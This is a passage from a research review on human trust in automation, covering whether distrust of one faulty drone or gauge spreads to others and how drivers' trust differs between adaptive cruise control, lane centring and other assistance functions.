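The 2016 paper reports less favorable results from the same approach. Walliser and colleagues wrote that when one drone was inaccurate and students had performance information, they rated the other drones as less trustworthy, even though those drones were always right. The students were also less accurate, checked more photographs, and spent longer on them.

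Both accounts can be true because they use different comparisons. Shaw's account compares the drones with each other, while the 2016 paper appears to compare the perfect drones with the same drones in a group where nothing was wrong. The invented ratings below show how this could work.

| Group | First drone | Each of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four drones perfect | 90 | 90 |
| First drone faulty, no information | 75 | 75 |
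| First drone faulty, with information | 50 | 80 |

Without information, trust in every drone is 15 points lower than in the group with no fault, so the spillover is 1. With information, trust is 40 points lower in the first drone and 10 points lower in the others, so the spillover is 0.25. The students in the last row distinguish the bad drone from the good ones but still trust the good ones too little.

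The "no information" result also has a simpler explanation than a system-wide strategy. Students who accept most labels without looking at the photographs have few chances to find out which drone is making mistakes, so they may give all four drones the same rating because they don't know which is worse. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since students who knew the accuracy rates still treated the good drones differently in practice. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of performance may not be enough to remove the effect. The experiment can't show whether the accuracy rates or the feedback helped more, because students got either both or neither.

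The pattern also appears in newer work. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, asked participants to monitor two drones while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The drone reliabilities were 60% and 90%, and the errors were either false alarms or misses. A low-reliability drone reduced both trust in a perfectly reliable drone and use of it. In the 161-student experiment, trust and use did not move in the same direction.

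### Fighter pilots and unlike tasks

Joseph Lyons, a scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, suspected that the effect might not appear outside student samples. He and his colleagues tested experienced fighter pilots in a study published as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* According to Dolan's (2024) news report on the study, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, 13 current and retired pilots flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator, monitoring four drones in each. One drone malfunctioned in four of the scenarios, and all the drones worked properly in the other two.

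In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a slide presentation from the research team, Mator and Piper explain that the faulty drone misbehaved by lagging behind in the formation before correcting itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike a valuable ground target, then rated the drones on a seven-point trust scale.

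The pilots distinguished the faulty drone from the others. Their trust in the reliable drones was not significantly lower when one of the four had made an error. In an interview with Dolan, Lyons said the team had found no evidence that, in realistic scenarios, bad experiences with one technology worsen people's views of similar ones.

The study found no evidence of spillover, but 13 people is a small sample for ruling it out. As a rough guide, a simple comparison of 13 people's ratings in two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust only if the fall is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Each pilot gave many ratings, which helps somewhat, but the study could still have missed moderate spillover. Lyons said that the sample was "pretty small" and that other researchers need to replicate the result.

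The pilots' choice of a drone for the strike shows that they knew which drone was worst, but not whether they trusted the other three as much as before. A pilot who had lost some trust in all four would still have to pick one, and would sensibly avoid the one that had lagged.

Atchley (2023), in *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, a master's thesis at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, also found a component-specific pattern. Participants supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. In the second of three blocks, the automation for a task involving animals became less reliable, and trust fell for that task only. Atchley tried to restore trust before the third block, without success. A coding fault affected one of the other two tasks, which used dials, and Atchley says that it compromised the findings. Because trust in the dial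 task is half of the evidence on whether distrust spread, the thesis gives a reason to repeat the experiment but little evidence that people separate components that are plainly different.

### Why the results differ

Lopez and Pak reviewed the conflicting results in 2020. The explanations they and others have proposed include how long people use the automation, how busy they are, whether they can do the work by hand, and how similar the components are. Researchers have directly manipulated very few of these factors, so most of the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways.

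**Length of exposure** is a plausible explanation, because people need time to learn what each component does. The operators of the pasteurisation plant ran it many times, whereas a gauge task can be finished in one sitting. But none of the experiments described here varied how long people spent on the same task. The pilots don't fit this explanation well, since they judged the drones separately after only six scenarios. Their years of flying may have taught them to watch several aircraft at once, but that is expertise rather than exposure to these particular drones.

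**Workload** explains the results less well. On this account, busy people can't spare the attention to track each component, so they form one overall impression. Keller and Rice's participants had a tracking task as well, but Rice and Geels removed it and still found system-wide trust, so a second task isn't necessary for the effect. Rice and Geels also changed the number of gauges and the type of error, which makes the two studies harder to compare. The pilots were monitoring four drones and preparing an attack, yet they showed no significant spillover. A proper test would give two groups the same gauges and only one of them a second task.

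Freedom to work manually might matter because it makes people decide about each component separately. An operator of the plant who distrusted one pump could run it by hand and leave the rest on automatic. The operator would then also learn how the pump behaved and how well they could control it. Participants in the gauge and drone experiments had less of this freedom. They could ignore an aid or check a photograph, but they did not take over a component and run it. This explanation also rests entirely on comparisons between studies.

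Similarity is the most intuitive explanation. Eight identical gauges with identical aids look like copies of the same product, so if one is bad, the others may be too. People have no such reason to judge a heater by a pump, which is why Shaw suggested testing dissimilar drones.

Lyons and his colleagues did vary how similar the drones were. In some scenarios all four came from one platform, called either "Snake" or "Lion", and in others there were two of each. The difference had no significant effect on pilots' trust. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care which type they were using. A more basic problem is that pilots showed no significant spillover even when the drones were identical, so there was nothing for the different names to reduce. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether unlike components would help people who do lump components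 together.

The results for imagined failures suggest that similarity is not a complete explanation. Oxygen masks have almost nothing in common with landing gear, nor does a fuel light with antilock brakes, yet trust in the unrelated devices fell. Those participants had no experience of the devices, so similarity may matter mainly after people have seen the components operate.

The experiments also differed in how easily people could tell which component was at fault. A drone falling out of formation is visible, and the pilots were told about any error they missed, but people can't tell that a target is mislabeled unless they check the photograph. This could explain the contrast between the pilots and the uninformed students even if expertise played no part. It is one of the few explanations that researchers have tested by manipulating it, and the results of Geels and colleagues and of Shaw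 suggest that it is partly right. Knowing which component is bad helps people rate the components separately, but they don't reliably act on the difference.

The pilots differed from the students in expertise, error visibility, task realism and type of fault. Giving students the pilots' task, or pilots the students' task, would be the quickest way to narrow down which of these differences matter.

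### How far a gauge resembles a car

A driver using ACC and lane centring is in some ways like someone watching gauges. Both supervise several automated components at once, decide when to accept or overrule them, and may have other things to do. An advantage of the gauge task over road studies is that the experimenter sets the reliability of every aid, and so knows that the second aid didn't get worse when trust in it falls. In a real car, ACC and lane centring may use the same camera, so a fault in one can be a genuine warning about the other. It is therefore harder with cars than with gauges to say whether people *should* lower their trust in both.

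The aids in the gauge task only give advice, whereas a car's functions control the car. A driver whose ACC brakes for no reason feels it immediately and knows that the speed control did it, or at least that the steering did not. This is more like seeing a drone fall out of formation than receiving a wrong recommendation, and it might make it easier for drivers to trust each function separately. ACC and lane centring also do visibly different jobs, unlike the identical gauges.

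Other differences could have the opposite effect on drivers. In the laboratory tasks, each gauge has its own labelled place on the screen, whereas the car's functions share a dashboard and often a brand name, and drivers frequently switch them on together. A driver may also not know which function caused a particular movement, such as slowing down in a bend.

Failure rates also differ greatly between the gauge experiments and real driving. A participant using an aid that is 70% reliable can see dozens of errors in a session, and no one would keep using ACC that failed so often. Drivers are more likely to go weeks without a serious failure and then have one that frightens them. The gauge experiments don't show how far the effect on trust spreads after a single rare failure.

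Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, but a student who misjudges a gauge in a laboratory task loses at most a few points, so it makes sense to save effort by treating all the aids alike. A driver at 70 mph has a much better reason to work out which function to watch. But fear after a near-collision could make a driver switch off every function, including those that worked.

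## Do drivers trust some functions more than others on the road?

On average, drivers do trust some functions more than others. In studies on public roads, they have mostly trusted adaptive cruise control (ACC) more than steering support, and those who could also use lane change assistance trusted it least. Unlike in the gauge and drone experiments, these ratings come from people who had just used the functions in real traffic. But the averages don't show that the difference in trust is the right size, or that drivers would keep trusting the steering if ACC performed badly.

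### Two motorway studies with 132 drivers

Ebinger and colleagues ran two studies on public motorways, with two Level 2 cars and 132 drivers altogether. ACC controlled the speed, and what the paper calls lane-keeping assistance did the steering. Manufacturers also use that name for systems that only nudge a car back when it drifts towards a line. But a Level 2 car has to steer continuously, so the function in these studies was a form of lane centring. In the second study, drivers could also use lane change assistance.

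Drivers in Study 1 trusted ACC more than lane centring. In Study 2, drivers trusted lane change assistance less than either of the other two functions. Trust generally rose over time in Study 1, the only study in which drivers' use of the automation reflected their trust.

The drivers in Study 1 also said what they were thinking as they drove. Like their ratings, their comments were more positive about ACC and more critical of lane centring. Yet they reported more difficulty interacting with ACC, probably because the driver has to set a speed, choose a gap and, on many cars, switch ACC on again after braking, while lane centring may need only one press of a button. A driver who struggles with the controls can still be confident that the car will slow down behind a lorry.

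Drivers' trust apparently depended more on how each function drove than on how easy it was to operate. If they had given a lower score to whichever function was more awkward to use, ACC should have received the lower score. A researcher who counted interaction problems instead of asking about trust would have ranked the two functions in the wrong order.

On average, drivers in Study 2 preferred ACC, followed by lane centring and then lane change assistance. The interviews suggest that they ranked lane centring below ACC because they doubted its reliability, and lane change assistance last because they saw little use for it. A driver may think that lane change assistance works perfectly and still not want it, since a lane change takes a few seconds and the driver has to check the mirror anyway. Preference is therefore a poor measure of trust in this function.

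Usefulness doesn't explain why drivers also *trusted* lane change assistance less. They may have judged correctly that its task is the hardest, because it must handle traffic coming from behind. But they may also have had less practice with it. On an hour's drive, ACC can run for 50 minutes while the driver asks for perhaps ten lane changes. If trust grows with experience, drivers will give a lower rating to a function they have barely tried, even if it works just as well. Comparing ratings after equal hours of driving doesn't remove this difference in practice.

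Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers adapt their trust to each function. The ratings support this in that levels of trust differed between functions. In the interviews, drivers' doubts about lane centring were at least partly about its performance, although perceived reliability is the driver's impression, not a count of failures. The rise in trust over time is harder to interpret, because ratings would go up whether drivers learned separately that each function worked or became more comfortable with the whole car.

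### One hundred drivers in several papers

Two newer papers look like independent confirmation. Stocker, Richter and Ebinger (2025), in *Feature-Specific Trust Calibration in Physical AI Systems*, combined repeated trust ratings with think-aloud comments and interviews. They found that trust differed significantly between the functions of partially automated cars and changed as drivers gained experience. Stocker (2025), in *USER ARCHETYPES OF PHYSICAL AI SYSTEMS*, used think-aloud comments from 100 non-professional drivers to describe four types of user.

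These are probably not new samples. Stocker and Ebinger both worked on the paper about 132 drivers, and the methods are much the same. If that paper's first study had 100 drivers, its second would have had 32, which is plausible. This doesn't prove that the drivers were the same people, but it would be a mistake to add 100 to 132 and conclude that 232 drivers showed the pattern. The same caution applies to any other report from this team on 100 motorway drivers.

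Stocker's four types are still useful for describing differences between people. Critical Users, Enthusiastic Adopters, Hesitant Sceptics and Passive Believers vary in how much they trust the automation and how actively they engage with it. As with the five invented drivers, an Enthusiastic Adopter might trust every function more than a Hesitant Sceptic does, even though both trust ACC more than the steering.

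Drivers who trust some functions more than others may still fail to adjust that trust to the situation. Neuhuber, Pretto and Kubicek (2022) found in *Interaction strategies with advanced driver assistance systems* that some drivers had difficulty adapting their trust and reliance to changing driving environments. At the extremes, some drivers' strategies suggested misuse and others' suggested disuse. This is a problem of temporal specificity. For example, a driver may rightly trust lane centring less than ACC on a well-marked motorway, but trust lane centring no less in roadworks, where the markings are confusing.

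### Older cars and current ones

American researchers had found a similar ranking several years earlier. In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that car insurers support, lent cars to 54 of its own employees, mostly for one to five days each. *Driver trust in five driver assistance technologies following real-world use* (Kidd, Cicchino and colleagues, 2017) reports that the participants drove 33,584 miles in four months. Afterwards, they rated each technology on five statements from the Jian scale, such as "I can trust the [system name]." Each technology's average score could range from −2 (strong distrust) to +2 (strong trust).

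| Technology | What it does | Average trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side-view assist | Warns of vehicles in the next lane or shows the lane on a screen | 0.98 |
| Forward collision warning | Warns of a likely crash ahead | 0.71 |
| ACC | Controls speed and distance | 0.67 |
| Lane departure warning | Warns when the car leaves its lane | 0.53 |
| Active lane keeping | Applies force to the steering wheel to help the driver stay in lane | 0.20 |

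Drivers trusted active lane keeping significantly less than ACC. The gap was 0.47 points, about 12% of the scale, but this may exaggerate the difference a driver would notice within one car, because all four models had ACC and only the Audi and the Honda had active lane keeping. The average rating for ACC in those two cars was about 0.5, so the gap was closer to 0.3.

When researchers asked participants what they liked least about ACC, about two-thirds mentioned how it worked or performed. They may still have trusted it fairly highly, because the researchers had asked for complaints, and a driver who finds ACC's braking a little harsh can still expect it to brake.

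The participants were also unusual drivers because they worked for a road-safety organisation and, before each loan, a researcher explained the technologies and their limitations to them, including that ACC might not detect stationary vehicles. They agreed to use the technologies as often as possible, so how often they used each one would reveal little about their trust. Ordinary buyers may get no such introduction, so their trust could be less specific than this group's.

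*Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure* (Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd, 2020) reports a second study from the institute, in which volunteers drove five cars with both speed and steering automation. They trusted ACC significantly more than lane centring in four of the five. Some also recorded moments when the automation made them uncomfortable, mostly when lane centring dealt poorly with ordinary road features such as hills and intersections.

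This second study gives some evidence that drivers were right to trust lane centring less, because it also gave them more trouble. It doesn't show whether the gap in trust was the right size. The uncomfortable moments also depended partly on the route, and the same lane centring might have caused far fewer of them on a flat motorway without intersections.

These studies covered older cars. The first used 2016 and 2017 models, and the second appeared in January 2020. Steering functions have changed since then, and some carmakers now allow hands-free driving on mapped roads. The difference in drivers' trust between speed control and steering may have shrunk, or drivers may now expect more from both.

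More recent evidence suggests that drivers still prefer ACC. FIA Region I, an association of motoring clubs, reports in *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026) that acceptance, trust and use are all high for ACC, while the results for lane-keeping assistance are "less satisfying". The report's category of lane-keeping assistance can include occasional corrections near a line as well as continuous steering, so the finding may not apply fully to lane centring.

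FIA Region I also infers from high levels of trust and use that ACC is improving road safety. That depends on whether drivers trust it in the right circumstances, which a ranking of functions does not show. High trust in ACC is helpful in slow, dense traffic that it handles well, but dangerous at 70 mph in a car whose ACC ignores stationary vehicles at that speed.

### Comfort, overrides and use

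Drivers' behaviour on the road might show which functions they prefer without relying on questionnaires. In the Corolla study near Delft, drivers overrode the steering about three times a minute, but Stapel and colleagues had no separate trust ratings for each function to compare this with. Drivers did report being less comfortable using lane centring than ACC, by about 7% of the scale. Stapel and colleagues note a similar result from an online survey of 629 users of driving automation.

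The small gap in comfort fits Toyota's design. ACC worked at any speed up to 180 km/h, whereas lane centring only assisted the driver's steering. If lane centring detected no steering from the driver, the car began to swerve and the function eventually switched off. Drivers therefore had good reason to be less comfortable leaving the steering to the car, even when it worked as designed.

The study also measured how well ACC kept a distance from the vehicle ahead. On quiet stretches of motorway, drivers without automation came within 0.8 seconds of that vehicle about 81 times an hour. With the automation on, this fell to about 11 times an hour. In heavier traffic it fell from 66 to 42. A longer gap gives the driver more time to react, so this is a real improvement in performance, although Toyota Motor Europe funded the study and employed one of its three authors.

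Drivers may not have given ACC much credit for preventing short gaps. They squeezed the thumb sensor to report risk in only about 3% of them. If people don't regard a short gap as dangerous, they have little reason to trust a function more for preventing it. By contrast, drivers could feel each disagreement with the steering through the wheel, although these disagreements rarely seemed dangerous to them either. Because drivers learn only from what they notice, trust that comes from experience can fail to reflect part of a function's capability.

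Stapel and colleagues also found no significant correlation between steering conflicts and trust after the drive (0.22, so drivers with more conflicts trusted the automation slightly more, if anything). The analysis included only about 25 drivers, and with so few, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to be significant. Some drivers may also have lost trust in the steering but kept their trust in ACC, which a single rating for "the automation" would largely hide.

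Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) recorded behaviour for much longer in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a study for the US road-safety regulator. They lent ten cars with speed and steering automation to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles and had both functions on for 70,384 of them, about a third. This shows that people were willing to use the two functions together, but not which function they trusted more. Miles driven with only one function on would be more informative, provided the car let drivers choose either one alone.

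Russell and colleagues also describe six cases in which participants explored the limits of the steering function. Such tests are risky on a public road, but they are one way for drivers to acquire specific trust. A driver who lets the steering reach its limit in a bend learns something about it that a month of following other cars with ACC would not teach.

### A ranking can coexist with system-wide trust

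Drivers can rank the functions consistently and still lose trust in all of them when one fails, so these rankings are compatible with the gauge experiments.

In the institute's first study, for example, participants rated their trust in ACC at 0.67 and in active lane keeping at 0.20. Suppose they had started at 1.17 and 0.70, then lowered both ratings by half a point after ACC braked roughly a few times. The final scores would be the same as those recorded, even though trust had fallen equally for both functions. The scores would also be the same if participants had judged each function entirely on its own record.

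Drivers may also trust one function more than another before they ever drive the car. They might trust ACC more because they have used ordinary cruise control for years, or because a steering error seems more frightening than late braking. They would then rate ACC above lane centring after almost any drive. Asking for ratings before the first drive would help researchers identify such expectations. But even if the gap between the two ratings changed afterwards, researchers could not tell from that change whether a problem with one function had affected trust in the other.

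### What differences between cars add

Comparisons between cars are more useful here, because drivers' general beliefs about steering and speed control should be much the same in any car. If trust in ACC is high in one model and low in another, something about the models probably affects that trust. Kidd and colleagues compared two technologies across their four cars and found a revealing pattern.

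| Car | Trust in ACC | Trust in side-view assist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 Infiniti QX60 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 2016 Toyota Prius | 0.75 | Not available |
| 2017 Audi Q7 | 0.72 | 1.17 |
| 2016 Honda Civic | 0.30 | 1.23 |

The Infiniti had the most trusted ACC and the least trusted side-view assist, while the Honda had the reverse. The participants' complaints may explain these differences. Many said the Honda's ACC changed speed late and harshly, a complaint they didn't make about the other cars. The Infiniti's side-view assist gave false alerts for guardrails, mailboxes and other objects beside the road. The Honda's version couldn't give false alerts because it showed a camera picture of the lane on the passenger side instead.

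The better explanation for this reversal is that participants responded to how each function behaved in the car they drove, rather than to a general impression of the car. If they had been impressed by a large, expensive vehicle, the Infiniti should have scored higher than the small Honda on both technologies. If the people who borrowed the Honda had been more suspicious of technology, they would have given its side-view assist a low score too.

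The evidence is stronger for side-view assist than for ACC. Trust in side-view assist differed clearly between the cars. For ACC, the overall difference between the four cars was borderline statistically significant, and only the Infiniti and the Honda differed significantly from each other. The same people gave both the ratings and the explanations, and someone who already dislikes a function may be quicker to notice its faults. An independent test of how smoothly each car braked would strengthen the evidence.

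Forward collision warnings show that trust doesn't always follow such differences. Participants with the Honda reported at least one warning on 70% of the days for which they filled in a survey, compared with 10% to 18% for the other cars. They complained that the Honda's warnings came too early and were often unnecessary. Trust in the warning system was lowest for the Honda, but it did not differ significantly between the cars. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, or some drivers may have taken the frequent warnings as a sign that the system was monitoring the road closely. They may also have minded an unnecessary beep less than unnecessary braking.

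The second institute study offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Drivers of the car labelled Vehicle B did not report significantly higher trust in ACC than in lane centring. If people distrusted all automated steering on principle, the gap should have appeared there as well. Vehicle B may have steered unusually well or controlled its speed unusually badly, though a gap that isn't significant may still exist. Specific behaviour also mattered, at least in drivers' own accounts. Reagan and colleagues found that drivers thought better of the automation overall when they agreed that it detected lane lines and moving vehicles consistently and steered smoothly.

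Comparing the cars provides a weak test of system-wide trust. If the Honda's poor ACC had badly damaged trust in its other functions, its side-view assist would probably not have scored highest of the three. But the Honda's side-view assist was also a different device, one that used a camera. It might have scored higher still, perhaps 1.5, in a car with better ACC. In that case distrust did spread, and the camera's advantages hid it.

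A cleaner comparison would keep the car and the steering the same and change only the ACC. A carmaker's software update can do this if it changes how the car brakes but not how it centres itself in the lane. Researchers could ask owners to rate both functions before and after such an update, and ask owners who had not yet received it at the same times. They could then see whether trust in the unchanged steering changed along with trust in the ACC.

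## Why might drivers judge the functions as one system?

Drivers might judge the functions as one system because they know too little about each, or because carmakers name and display them as a package. A good impression of one part of the car might also affect how drivers see the rest. Or they might judge functions that rarely act by the ones they see working constantly. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same driver. Surveys show that poor knowledge of the functions is common, but researchers have rarely checked whether poorly informed drivers give the functions more similar trust ratings, or lose trust in all of them when one fails.

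### Not knowing what the car has or can do

Drivers can't have a separate opinion of a function if they don't know their car has it. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans with cars from model year 2021 or later. A Consumer Reports catalogue listed ACC and lane-keeping assistance as standard on all of these cars. Yet 17.1% of the drivers said their car had no ACC, and 29.4% said it had no lane-keeping assistance. Mohammad and colleagues describe lane-keeping assistance only as temporary control of the car's sideways position, so the term may cover both lane centring and systems that just correct a drift.

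Drivers were wrong about lane-keeping assistance more often than about ACC, yet slightly more of them were very or fully confident in their answer about it (77.5%, compared with 73.4% for ACC). Drivers of newer cars were more likely to know that they had lane-keeping assistance, from about 61% of those with a 2021 car to over 90% of those with a 2025 car.

The researchers checked the answers against the catalogue rather than each car, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been right. Because every car should have had both functions, the survey could identify drivers who didn't realize their car had a function, but not those who made the more dangerous mistake of believing it had one that it lacked.

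Overlooking a function probably explains little about how regular users judge the automation, because drivers who were both wrong and unsure about having a function were especially likely to say they had never tried it. Someone who has never used lane centring has no experience of it to confuse with ACC. Still, some drivers seem to ignore the automation as a whole. Among drivers who were wrong about having ACC, 88% of those who said they had never tried lane-keeping assistance said the same of ACC, about twice the rate for the whole group.

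Knowing that a function exists is easier than knowing where it stops working. DeGuzman and Donmez tested this with 51 questions about ACC and 38 about lane-keeping assistance, based on earlier questionnaires and owner's manuals. Drivers gained points for correct answers and lost them for wrong ones, and the more confident they were, the more they gained or lost. On the resulting scale, answering "I don't know" to everything would score 50%. Owners averaged about 56% for each function. People who had never used either function scored only one or two percentage points lower, so owning the car seems to teach drivers very little about its limits.

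Owners were more inclined than non-owners to agree that a function could do what a statement described, whether or not the statement was true. Both groups overestimated the functions more often than they underestimated them. They got 39–45% of the answers wrong where a mistake meant overestimating the function, but less than 25% where it meant underestimating it. For example, 37% of owners thought that lane-keeping assistance would make evasive steering manoeuvres.

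This optimism could raise trust in each function without making drivers treat the functions as one. Among non-owners, those who knew more about a function trusted it less. Among owners, DeGuzman and Donmez found no significant relationship between knowledge and trust, but the sample may have been too small to detect one. By the usual formula, detecting relationships as weak as the non-owners' takes about 90 people for ACC and 270 for lane-keeping assistance. The survey had 94 owners of cars with ACC and 62 with lane-keeping assistance.

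DeGuzman and Donmez asked about trust in the two functions separately, so their data could show whether well-informed drivers distinguish between them more. However, they analysed each function on its own, so they did not answer that question.

A follow-up survey hints that people do judge the functions separately. In it, 193 of the respondents rated how likely they would be to do other things while driving, such as eating or texting by voice, with neither function on, one on, and both on. The scale ran from 1 (not at all likely) to 5 (extremely likely), and the table shows how much each combination raised the average.

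| Functions switched on | Owners | Non-owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane-keeping assistance only | +0.11 | +0.21 |
| ACC only | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | +0.34 | +0.42 |

The combined effect of the two functions is almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, as if people judged each one separately. If they had seen a single system, switching on the second function should have made less difference. But people were only reporting what they intended to do, and answering the same question four times may have encouraged them to vary their answers. The effect of lane-keeping assistance alone was also not statistically significant in this sample of only 43 owners.

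Knowledge is just as uneven among people who use more advanced cars. In *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, Huang, He and colleagues (2023) surveyed 287 users in China whose cars could do more than hold a speed and a lane, such as change lanes or recognise traffic lights. Participants rated their agreement with 49 statements about what the car could and couldn't do, and the researchers converted the answers into scores out of 100. Answering at random would score about 50.

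| Subject of the statements | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| What ACC does | 68.4 |
| What lane centring does | 56.2 |
| What the functions beyond these do | 56.0 |
| Where the automation has difficulty | 62.2 |

Only 27 participants (9%) had a relatively strong understanding of both ACC and lane centring. The correlation between knowledge of the two was 0.29, so a driver who understood ACC well might know little about lane centring. Huang and colleagues recruited people through car forums and owners' groups, so ordinary owners may know even less.

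Drivers may need to understand the automation to trust each function appropriately, but Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) found that a correct understanding of its capabilities and limitations did not guarantee proper use. They interviewed 103 users of partial automation for *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, and the driver quoted in the title apparently knew that he or she trusted the car too much.

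### One package that comes apart while driving

Huang and colleagues referred only to "ADAS" (advanced driver assistance systems) in their questionnaire, without naming ACC or lane centring, because drivers may not be aware of the separate functions. They point out that carmakers tend to "pack" the functions into a single product, such as Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot or XPeng's Navigation Guided Pilot. Participants therefore gave one trust rating for all the functions together, which averaged 4.1 out of 5. Using a single rating was a sensible way to avoid confusing people, but it can't show whether they trusted the functions differently.

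The car's brand was one predictor of trust in this survey. Brands differ in how their cars brake and steer, so drivers of one brand may trust their cars more because the cars drive better. The finding therefore doesn't by itself show that a brand name creates an overall impression.

Confusing names seem to cause some uncertainty. Mohammad and colleagues found that, among drivers who weren't sure which functions they had, those who had answered correctly were more likely to blame confusing names than those who had answered wrongly. But this finding is about whether drivers can identify a function, and a driver who is unsure what the steering support is called may still judge its performance separately.

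A package is particularly confusing when one function switches off and another stays on. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government body responsible for main roads, defines mode confusion in *Who is driving?* as "uncertainty and misconceptions regarding who has what control over the driving task". For a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, Kim (2024) compared the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands. When ACC and the steering support are both on, the functions that switch off when the driver brakes depend on the brand and model. A driver who learns what braking switches off in one car may therefore be wrong about another.

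Kim also asked 838 drivers, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, what they would expect to happen. They imagined using partial automation and then pressing the brake, turning the steering wheel or pressing the accelerator. After each action, they said whether the driver or the car would mainly be performing each task. (The same survey appears as a journal article, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, so the two publications count as one study.)

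| What the driver does | Driver now steers | Driver now controls distance | Driver now controls speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presses the brake | 76.9% | 84.8% | 87.4% |
| Turns the steering wheel | 93.9% | 47.1% | 46.1% |
| Presses the accelerator | 55.6% or 44.4% | 73.0% | 86.4% |

For steering after the accelerator, the dissertation's text and chart disagree about which answer had the majority. Either way, people were divided.

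If everyone thought of the automation as a single system, they would expect any intervention to switch all of it off. Most respondents did expect braking to do this, but just over half thought the car would still control speed and distance after the driver turned the wheel. Almost everyone thought the driver would then be steering, so at least four in ten respondents must have expected one function to stop and the other to continue.

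The survey introduced the scenarios as actions or events that might lead to "the partial driving automation" being turned off, which suggests a single system with a single switch. Many respondents distinguished between the functions despite this wording, which makes the result more impressive. But only 435 of the 838 had ever used ACC, and only 284 had used lane-keeping assistance, so many were guessing about functions they had never used.

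Their expectations were also sometimes wrong. Nearly everyone thought turning the wheel would leave the driver in charge of the steering, but in several of the cars Kim examined, the steering support stays on. This mistake may not matter much, because more than 99% of respondents said they would keep their hands on the wheel.

Mode confusion could still distort what drivers learn about each function. For example, a driver might brake for a merging van in a car where braking cancels ACC but not lane centring. The steering wheel keeps making small corrections, so the automation still seems to be on. If the car then approaches a slow lorry without braking, the driver may conclude that "the system" failed to detect the lorry, when ACC was off and lane centring was working properly. The driver could then lose trust in both functions, although neither has failed.

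Kim's survey doesn't test this account, because it asked who would be in control, not whom or what people trusted. Researchers could test the effect of packaging by giving two groups the same car, with one name and icon for all the functions in the first group and a separate name and icon for each function in the second. If packaging matters, the first group's trust ratings for ACC and lane centring should be more alike than the second group's. There may also be causes beyond names and icons. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, who simulated a car with two levels of automation, think the way drivers interact with such systems shows that the problem "extends beyond UI [user interface] design".

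### The halo effect

In the halo effect, a good impression of one feature makes people judge an unrelated feature more favourably. A driver might like the crisp graphics on the central screen and therefore expect the car to brake well. This driver may know that the screen and the brakes are separate, unlike someone who is confused by how the functions are packaged.

Frison, Wintersberger and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator for *In UX We Trust* (2019). The 48 participants drove a Level 2 car whose automation was either perfect or faulty. As they drove, they did tasks on an infotainment system that varied in attractiveness and ease of use. The combination of these conditions affected people's trust in the vehicle, and the researchers concluded that all aspects of a vehicle's design contribute to trust in it.

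This is the most direct test of any of the four explanations, because the researchers changed the suspected cause instead of comparing people who already differed. But it tested how the screen affected trust in the vehicle, and people could reasonably consider the screen when judging the vehicle. To show a halo effect between driving functions, an experiment would have to make the steering better or worse, leave the speed control unchanged, and ask specifically about the speed control.

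Evidence from real roads suggests that any halo effect is limited. Drivers in the first study by Ebinger and colleagues trusted ACC more than lane centring, even though they found ACC harder to operate. In the American insurance institute's comparison of four cars, the model with the least trusted ACC had the most trusted side-view assist.

Similar ratings for two functions may also reflect the person more than the car. In DeGuzman and Donmez's survey, non-owners who were more familiar with technology trusted both functions more. A three-point difference on the ten-point familiarity scale was associated with about 0.4 points more trust in ACC and 0.3 in lane-keeping assistance, out of 5. These people had never used either function, so a good experience with one can't have improved their opinion of the other.

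The owners' tendency to agree that a function could do almost anything looks more like a halo effect. A driver who finds that ACC keeps a comfortable gap may assume that it also handles sharp bends and stationary cars. This halo effect would be between sub-functions of ACC, so it could occur even in someone who distinguishes sharply between ACC and lane centring. But the survey can't establish whether owning the car made people optimistic or optimists were more likely to buy it.

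### Judging rare events by common ones

Drivers can watch lane centring work whenever it is on, which over 10,000 miles at 60 mph is about 167 hours. In the same distance, they might never come up behind a stationary car on a motorway. If the steering has always been smooth, they may conclude that the car is good at driving, and therefore that it will notice a stationary car too. This inference has some basis, since the two functions may share a camera, but smooth steering is weak evidence that ACC will brake.

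A driver's own experience is unlikely to correct this belief. Suppose ACC fails to brake for half of all stationary cars, and each driver meets one a year. Even if every driver waited to see what the car would do, half would have seen only a success after a year. Careful drivers learn even less about the car's rare failures, because they brake early and never find out whether ACC would have braked.

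Some research that DeGuzman and Donmez review fits this account. In a 2016 survey of Tesla Autopilot users by Dikmen and Burns, 62% had experienced at least one unexpected or unusual behaviour, but only 14% had experienced two or more. Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers who had read about limitations in the manual gradually forgot the ones they never encountered. When drivers see something odd, they may not know which limitation caused it.

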